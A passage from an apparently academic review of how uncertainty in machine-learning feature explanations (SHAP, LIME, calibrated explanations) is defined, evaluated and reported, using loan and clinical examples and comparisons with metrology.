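The clinicians' preferences partly support Zhu and colleagues' rule of withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. But fewer than half wanted the system to withhold its recommendation in that case, and some wanted both the options and a warning.

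The survey shows that clinicians can distinguish the two situations when someone describes them in words, but not that the distinction leads to better decisions or that a clinician could use figures such as 0.29 and 0.71 bits. The descriptions were correct by design, whereas a real system has to estimate the split and may get it wrong. Most respondents came from a single hospital system.

Readers may struggle to tell what the uncertainty refers to. *FINCH* (2025) tested a plot that displays uncertainty and shows how features combine to affect a prediction. All the participants were very experienced with machine learning, but the word "uncertainty" confused them at first, and one thought it referred to the model's prediction. A loan applicant is even less likely to realise that "income: 8 ± 4" may mean the explanation is unstable even though the decision is very stable.

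A user's doubt about a system can also be of either kind. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) explains that people may fail to predict a system's behaviour because they have seen too little of it or because it behaves inconsistently. A loan officer can resolve the first problem by watching more decisions. If an explainer gives different reasons each time she runs it, she will learn with more experience that the reasons vary, but not which ones she will get next.

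### False confidence and discarded advice

The main argument for showing uncertainty is that an explanation without it can create false confidence. Förster and colleagues warn of an "illusion of certainty" that can lead to poor decisions and make it harder to hold anyone accountable. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* gives some support for this, since the explanations it tested made people more confident but no more accurate. Warren and colleagues' participants became more cautious when certainty was low.

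But showing a confidence score can lead people to trust a system too much. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with a system that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores increased trust so much that the clinicians over-relied on the system and became less accurate. Low scores reduced agreement and made diagnosis slower. Similarly, in one of the two studies in the medical review, showing the system's certainty improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the certainty was very high. Rezaeian and colleagues added information in a fixed order, from a bare diagnosis to a map of the suspected tumour with areas of high and low confidence, so differences between these stages may partly reflect practice or fatigue.

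Showing uncertainty can also make people discard good advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study in which confidence information did not improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the model. Suppose a model is right about 60% of borderline loan applications, and a loan officer working alone is right about 55%. If she sees the low confidence score and decides these cases herself, she will make more mistakes, even though the score was accurate. Deciding them herself would help only if she knew something the model did not, or could ask the applicant for more information.

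Too much information can also overload readers. This may have happened in the wine study, where error bars slowed people down without improving their decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, because these explanations may encourage over-reliance at other times. Förster and colleagues suggest that moderate uncertainty may make people reflect, while too much may make them dismiss accurate recommendations, but they leave this question to future experiments.

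Showing uncertainty may also shift blame to the reader. LaRocco and colleagues asked who was responsible when a clinician approved the system's prescription and the patient was harmed. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5, when the system had reported low rather than high confidence. A bank could similarly use a warning to hold its loan officers responsible for errors they had no way to detect.

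Förster and colleagues reviewed 92 papers and found little evidence on how uncertainty affects trust, reliance and decisions, whether or not the system communicates it. Most of the user studies they found measured only short-term effects. They also point out that much research assumes people's feedback is always right, although readers may be unsure of their own judgement. Researchers have mostly studied the four sources of uncertainty separately, so there is little evidence on how readers cope with several at once. Warren and colleagues varied the model's certainty and the type of explanation, but not how uncertain the explanation itself was. Their experiment therefore does not show whether a loan officer could tell a confident prediction with unstable reasons from an uncertain prediction with stable ones.

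## What must be stated for an uncertain explanation to be meaningful

A loan officer who reads "income: 8 ± 4" needs to know what the 8 describes before she can interpret the ± 4. The 8 may describe the model that scored this applicant, the models that the bank's data would support, or borrowers in general. The uncertainty differs in each case, so an interval calculated for one can be badly wrong for another.

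### One importance, three targets

Suppose a bank's linear model raises an applicant's predicted chance of repaying by 8 percentage points for every extra £10,000 of income. The importance of income then has three readings:

| Target | Importance of £10,000 | Reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 8 exactly | None, because the 8 is a weight in the formula |
| The models the data allow | 8 ± 4 | Other samples of borrowers would give other weights, with a standard deviation of 2 |
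| The world | 10 ± 5 | The sample of borrowers, and errors in their recorded incomes |

The last row assumes that random errors make up a fifth of the variance in recorded incomes. Such errors reduce the fitted slope to four-fifths of the true slope if income is unrelated to the model's other features. People whose true incomes differ by £10,000 therefore differ by 8/0.8 = 10 points. Data on a million more borrowers would shrink the interval in the middle row almost to nothing but leave it centred on 8. An applicant who challenges her refusal should still be told 8, because the model used that weight.

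Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that research on interpretation often confuses model auditing with scientific inquiry, two purposes that Marx and colleagues also distinguish. An auditor is sceptical of the model, compares it with known facts or legal standards, and may want to know how it treats combinations of features that never occur. A scientist has to trust the model enough to learn from it and has no use for those combinations.

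Their example is a researcher who wants to know how pupils' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model with one feature answers directly: each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 points in mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features reduces the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the relationship she asked about. Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps for getting an answer from it:

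1. Express the question as a quantity. Here it is the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Check that a perfect model could answer it. A perfect model would predict the average mathematics grade for every combination of features, and averaging these predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade gives the quantity.
3. Define the same calculation for any model, in such a way that a nearly perfect model gives a nearly correct answer.
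4. Carry out the calculation with the available data. Because few pupils share some of the grades, the researcher adds copies of each record with the Portuguese grade moved by up to three points.
5. Estimate how wrong the answer may be.

The last step involves two errors. Estimation error comes from averaging over a limited number of pupils, and model error comes from using the trained network instead of a perfect one. Freiesleben and colleagues plotted one confidence band for estimation error alone and another for both errors, and most of the uncertainty was model error. For Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, the researcher can be confident in the relationship. Outside that range there are few pupils, and the true average may be far from the estimate. If she published only the narrower band, it would be correct for her network but would greatly understate the uncertainty about the relationship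 in the schools.

The wider band assumes that training produces the perfect model on average over many possible datasets, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. It fails for the ridge regression in Marx and colleagues' simulation, which consistently underestimated the real cause. Resampling the same data may also make the bands too narrow. Even a correct band covers only the average grade, and the network's predictions for individual pupils typically miss by about 3 points (the square root of 8.9). The band also does not show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve anyone's mathematics. Answering that question requires a causal model.

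### True to the model or true to the data

As in the earlier example of income and spending, a single model's SHAP values depend on the method used to fill in the unknown features. Interventional SHAP uses everyone's records, while conditional SHAP uses only the records of people who resemble the applicant in the known features.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave this dispute its name. Interventional values are "true to the model" because they credit only features that the model uses, while conditional values are "true to the data" because they respect the correlations between features. The paper concludes that the right choice depends on the application. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.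 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version as the default for tree models, and regards a Shapley value as underdetermined unless this choice is stated.

The choice also affects how uncertain the result is. Conditional values require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is a further source of error. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data and can be counterintuitive. Suppose a model's score is an applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the average, and one applicant scores 2. The bank also records phone numbers, which the model ignores. A program that averages over applicants with the same phone number finds only her, so the phone number seems to reveal her income. Income and phone number then each get an attribution of 1. Running the program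 again would give the same result, so an interval based on repeated runs would have zero width.

Readers can also mistake "true to the data" for "true about the world". Conditional values still describe the model's predictions, so they give a wrong picture of the world if those predictions are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer conditional methods for scientific questions because interventional methods test the model on unrealistic records. But the researchers also require an estimate of model error, which conditional methods do not provide.

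### What "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean for an explanation

Once the target is clear, a statement has to specify which uncertainties the interval includes. Many researchers label these "aleatoric" and "epistemic". *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) uses "aleatoric" for the variation in an explanation when the input changes slightly, and "epistemic" for its variation over repeated runs of a network with some units randomly switched off.

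They illustrate the first usage with a network that detects coronary artery disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). They disturbed the recordings in four ways and measured how consistently the explanation highlighted the same places. When the disturbances imitated a patient's movement, average consistency was 0.85 for correctly classified recordings and 0.46 for misclassified ones. With simple random noise, the gap was smaller (0.98 against 0.87).

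For the second usage, Salvi and colleagues ran a brain-scan network 20 times on each image and compared the heat maps with the usual one. The average rank correlation was 0.76 for correct predictions and 0.54 for wrong ones. Both kinds of variation can therefore help find wrong predictions, but neither experiment tested whether the highlighted regions were the right ones. They acknowledge that a network may consistently find the relevant region and still misinterpret it.

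Sokol and colleagues object that these meanings do not match the ones used for predictions. Two simple cases show how far apart they can be:

| Case | Aleatoric uncertainty of the prediction | Variation in a gradient explanation when the input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all borrowers repay, whatever their income | 1 bit | None, because the prediction is always 50% |
| The outcome is exactly the square of the input | None | Considerable, because the slope changes with the input |

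Their other objection is that the "epistemic" part mixes variation between models with noise from the explainer. This does not apply to Salvi and colleagues' heat maps, because Grad-CAM, the gradient method that produced them, involves no random sampling. It does apply when researchers use the same label for LIME or sampled SHAP values. Sokol and colleagues add that the explained model may output only a class, without probabilities, and then it is unclear how the explainer's uncertainty relates to the model's.

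In another usage, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) calls uncertainty in the input data aleatoric and uncertainty in the model epistemic. A reader who sees "aleatoric" next to an explanation may therefore think of random outcomes, noisy inputs or an explanation that is sensitive to its input.

A defender of the labels can reply that they have always been relative. Hüllermeier and Waegeman tie them to a given set of features, outcomes and candidate models, and Löfström and colleagues also describe them as dependent on context. If the uncertain quantity is an explanation instead of an outcome, epistemic uncertainty is whatever further data or computation could remove. That includes variation between models and the explainer's noise, and Löfström and colleagues classify uncertainty from post hoc explainers as epistemic. On this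 view, explanation researchers have extended the term "epistemic" consistently.

The reply works better for "epistemic" than for "aleatoric". If "epistemic" means reducible, much of the uncertainty from noisy inputs is epistemic too. A hospital can average four ECGs instead of relying on one, which halves the standard deviation of independent noise, and a bank can ask an applicant for her payslips. Yet Löfström and colleagues list measurement error as aleatoric and not reducible. Even if "epistemic" is used consistently, a bank still most needs to know whether to collect more data or run the explainer for longer. The label doesn't distinguish these cases, but the bank can use the variance split described earlier to do so.

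It is clearer to name the sources of uncertainty: errors in the input, variation between trained models, and the explainer's sampling. Sokol and colleagues suggest basing the definitions on models that people can read directly, which have no explainer noise because they need no separate explainer. They concede that reliably estimating uncertainty for such models is still a major obstacle.

### Calibrated explanations

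Calibrated explanations, a method by Löfström and colleagues, give each feature importance an interval based on calibrated probabilities. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) presents a more efficient version. For a loan applicant, the basic method works roughly as follows:

1. The bank sets aside borrowers whose outcomes it knows and does not use them to train the model.
2. The program adds the applicant to these borrowers as if she had defaulted, and calculates the share who repaid among those with similar scores. It then does the same as if she had repaid.
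3. It changes one feature of her record at a time and repeats step 2 for each altered record.
4. The importance of a feature is her original probability minus the average probability for the records in which that feature was changed. The intervals for those altered records give the importance its own interval.

Suppose nine of the borrowers have the same score as the applicant and six of them repaid. Counting her as a defaulter gives 6/10 = 60%, and counting her as having repaid gives 7/10 = 70%. The method combines the two ends of this interval into a single estimate of 64%. With 99 such borrowers, of whom 66 repaid, the interval would be 66% to 67%, so a narrower interval means the bank has more evidence for that score. If her credit history were long instead of short, the interval might be 80% to 84%. The importance of her short history is therefore between 64 − 84 = −20 and 64 − 80 =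 −16 percentage points.

The bank can check the interval from 60% to 70% by waiting to see how many such applicants repay, but it can't check the interval from −20 to −16 this way, because no borrower's file will record how many points her credit history contributed. The figures of 80% and 84% are also for an altered record, and there may be no real applicant with that combination of features. The calibration may therefore not cover them, since it applies to real applicants who resemble the borrowers set aside.

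*Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) makes a similar point about all explainers that alter the input. Such explanations are reliable only if the model is also calibrated on the altered inputs, and since calibration is a property of groups, nobody can evaluate it for a single case. The paper proves a limit on how far an explanation can be from that of a perfectly calibrated model. With probability 1 − *δ*, the mean squared difference between the two sets of attributions is at most

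2 × (largest calibration error on altered inputs) + √(8 ln(1/*δ*))

For a probability of 95%, the second term alone is 4.9. But attributions that are differences between probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared difference cannot exceed 4. The theorem supports the idea that calibration matters, but it cannot justify a 95% interval for such attributions, even if the calibration error is zero.

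Perfectly calibrated models can also have different explanations. In the earlier model, which is perfectly calibrated and gives every applicant a 90% chance of repaying, every feature has an importance of zero. In a more detailed model that is equally well calibrated, income can have a large importance.

### What coverage can mean

For a prediction interval, 95% coverage means that it contains the observed outcome 95% of the time. An interval for an explanation needs something to take the place of the observed outcome, and researchers have used several substitutes:

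| Substitute for the true explanation | What good coverage shows |
|---|---|
| A much longer run of the same explainer on the same model | The interval describes the explainer's sampling noise correctly |
| The known answer in simulated data | The method works when reality resembles the simulation |
| Explanations supplied by people | The explanations include what those people consider important |
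| Recorded concepts, such as whether an animal has stripes | The network recognises the concepts on which it bases its answer |

Slack and colleagues checked their intervals against the longer run and describe them as having a 95% chance of containing the feature importance. The claim is reasonable if "feature importance" means the coefficient LIME would reach with unlimited copies. A reader who takes it to mean the importance of income for repaying loans would be badly misled.

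*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats an explanation as the set of words in a question that are essential to the answer, and relies on human annotators to mark them. The method then enlarges the model's own selection until it contains, on average, at least a chosen share of the marked words. With a share of 80% and five marked words per question, the set would contain at least four of them on average. The guarantee holds even if the model's own scores are poor, but a set containing every word in the question would also satisfy it. The model may also have based its answer on a word that nobody marked, so agreement with the annotators does not show why it gave that answer.

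Concepts are easier to check. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) studies networks that predict through an intermediate layer of concepts. If the data record the true concepts, a researcher can count how often the conformal sets contain them, just as with predictions. The paper also covers networks trained without recorded concepts, where this check is impossible.

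Even a successful check applies only to certain cases and conditions. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) argues that "the model is calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies which groups of cases were checked and what stayed fixed when the check was repeated. As with conformal prediction, good coverage over all applicants can hide poor coverage of unusual ones. A bank's intervals might also be accurate for one frozen model but fail if the bank retrains it every month.

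### The comparison with measurement science

Metrology, the science of measurement, has established rules for reporting uncertainty. A laboratory first defines the measurand, which is the "quantity intended to be measured" in the field's international vocabulary, quoted in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory then reports the value with its uncertainty. Adel and colleagues, at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, stress that a measurement without an uncertainty is incomplete. Most feature attributions would fail both requirements.

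Metrologists also divide uncertainty into two types, but along different lines. Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling of Measuring Systems*, explain that laboratories evaluate Type A contributions statistically, from repeated measurements. Type B contributions represent influences such as the equipment and the environment, and laboratories often estimate them from other information, such as a calibration certificate. The types therefore mainly reflect how someone arrived at a figure, while "aleatoric" and "epistemic" concern whether more data would reduce it. All four combinations are possible:

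| | From repeated observations (Type A) | From other information (Type B) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | The variation in outcomes among 1,000 similar borrowers | A published default rate for such borrowers |
| Epistemic | The variation in an attribution across 20 retrained models | An expert's allowance for having chosen the wrong type of model |

Metrologists list every source of uncertainty in an uncertainty budget and combine their contributions. Suppose the bank replaces its linear model with a neural network and uses an explainer to estimate the importance of income. The estimate varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points from the explainer's sampling and 2 points from retraining. If the two sources are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 points, so an interval of two standard deviations either side is about ±4 points.

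An uncertainty budget is harder to complete for a learned model than for a thermometer, because a model learned from data adds uncertainty of its own, which laboratories need ways to evaluate. Schiering and colleagues point out that a measurement model adds none when the physical relationships are fully known. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction: errors in the training data, inputs that don't determine the class, the choice of model, the estimated parameters, and errors in the new input. The second source covers the uncertainty about the phone customer, which had no obvious place in Förster and colleagues' scheme. The list covers only the prediction, so a bank would have to add the uncertainty that comes from the explainer.

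The standard guide to measurement uncertainty deals with quantities, not class labels. Bilson and colleagues extend its approach by giving every class a probability. The same idea would suit explanations that are not numbers. For example, the main reason for refusing a loan applicant is a label, so it can't have a margin of error, but a bank could report that short credit history was the main reason in 70% of retrained models.

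A more basic objection to the comparison is that a LIME coefficient, unlike the temperature of a room, does not exist until someone chooses the size of the neighbourhood. But metrology also has quantities that depend on how they are measured. Rockwell hardness depends on the shape of the tip and the force with which a machine presses it into the metal, so engineers specify both. Anyone reporting an explanation likewise needs to specify the explainer's settings, because they are part of the definition of the quantity.

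### What researchers have reported

Löfström and colleagues' survey of 46 papers, from March 2026, shows how far research on explanations is from these standards. Its list of papers gives the following totals:

| Type of uncertainty studied | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both aleatoric and epistemic | 19 |
| Epistemic only | 13 |
| Aleatoric only | 4 |
| Unclear or unspecified | 10 |

The survey reports that definitions generally became more precise from about 2023, but its list gives only limited support for this. Two of the seven papers published up to 2022 left the type of uncertainty unspecified, as did six of the 22 from 2024. But a missing label is not always a fault. Slack and colleagues' paper, one of the ten that don't specify a type, defines the sampling noise it measures more exactly than many papers that use the standard terms.

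The survey found more serious weaknesses in how researchers evaluated their methods. Most judged explanations indirectly, by the model's performance or the explanations' stability. But a model can be accurate even when the explanation is poor, and stability does not show that an interval has the right width. Researchers reported calibration and coverage inconsistently, and existing measures rarely capture how uncertainty passes from the model to the explanation. Only a few papers considered whether people could understand or trust the result, and these often relied on experts' impressions.

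The survey covers peer-reviewed papers found in two databases up to April 2025, so it misses more recent work and most preprints. Five of the 46 papers share at least one author with the survey, and four of those five are about calibrated explanations, an approach the survey recommends. This overlap is a reason for some caution about the recommendation, but not about the survey's finding that there are gaps in evaluation throughout the field.

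### The items of a usable statement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The items include the model and the output being explained, the baseline, the treatment of unknown features, the number of samples, the random seeds and estimates of the variance. Reporting these would remove much of the ambiguity about the method. But the checklist has no item for whether the reported interval includes variation between models, so a study could complete all ten items and report an importance of 8 ± 1 when equally good models give anything from 4 to 12.

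A usable statement also has to say which sources of uncertainty the interval leaves out. For the bank's neural network, two such statements might contain the following:

| Item | About the model that refused the applicant | About the models the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The average change in this network's prediction when recorded income rises by £10,000 | The same quantity for networks trained on other samples of borrowers |
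| Sources included | The explainer's sampling | The explainer's sampling and retraining |
| Sources held fixed | The network, the recorded data and the explainer's settings | The type of network, the features, the errors in recorded incomes and the explainer's settings |
| Method | 100 runs of the explainer | 20 retrained networks with ten runs each |
| Evidence of calibration | 95 of 100 test intervals contained the result of a much longer run | 94% of intervals contained the known answer in simulated data |
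| Result | 8 ± 1 | 8 ± 4 |

Both results can be correct, but neither is an estimate of how income affects repayment. To get one, the bank would have to estimate the errors in recorded incomes and justify trusting this type of network. It would also have to make causal assumptions to predict what a pay rise would do.

A regulator may want the whole table, but an applicant needs much less. The bank could tell her, "This figure describes how our system scored you, but it doesn't predict what would happen if you earned more."
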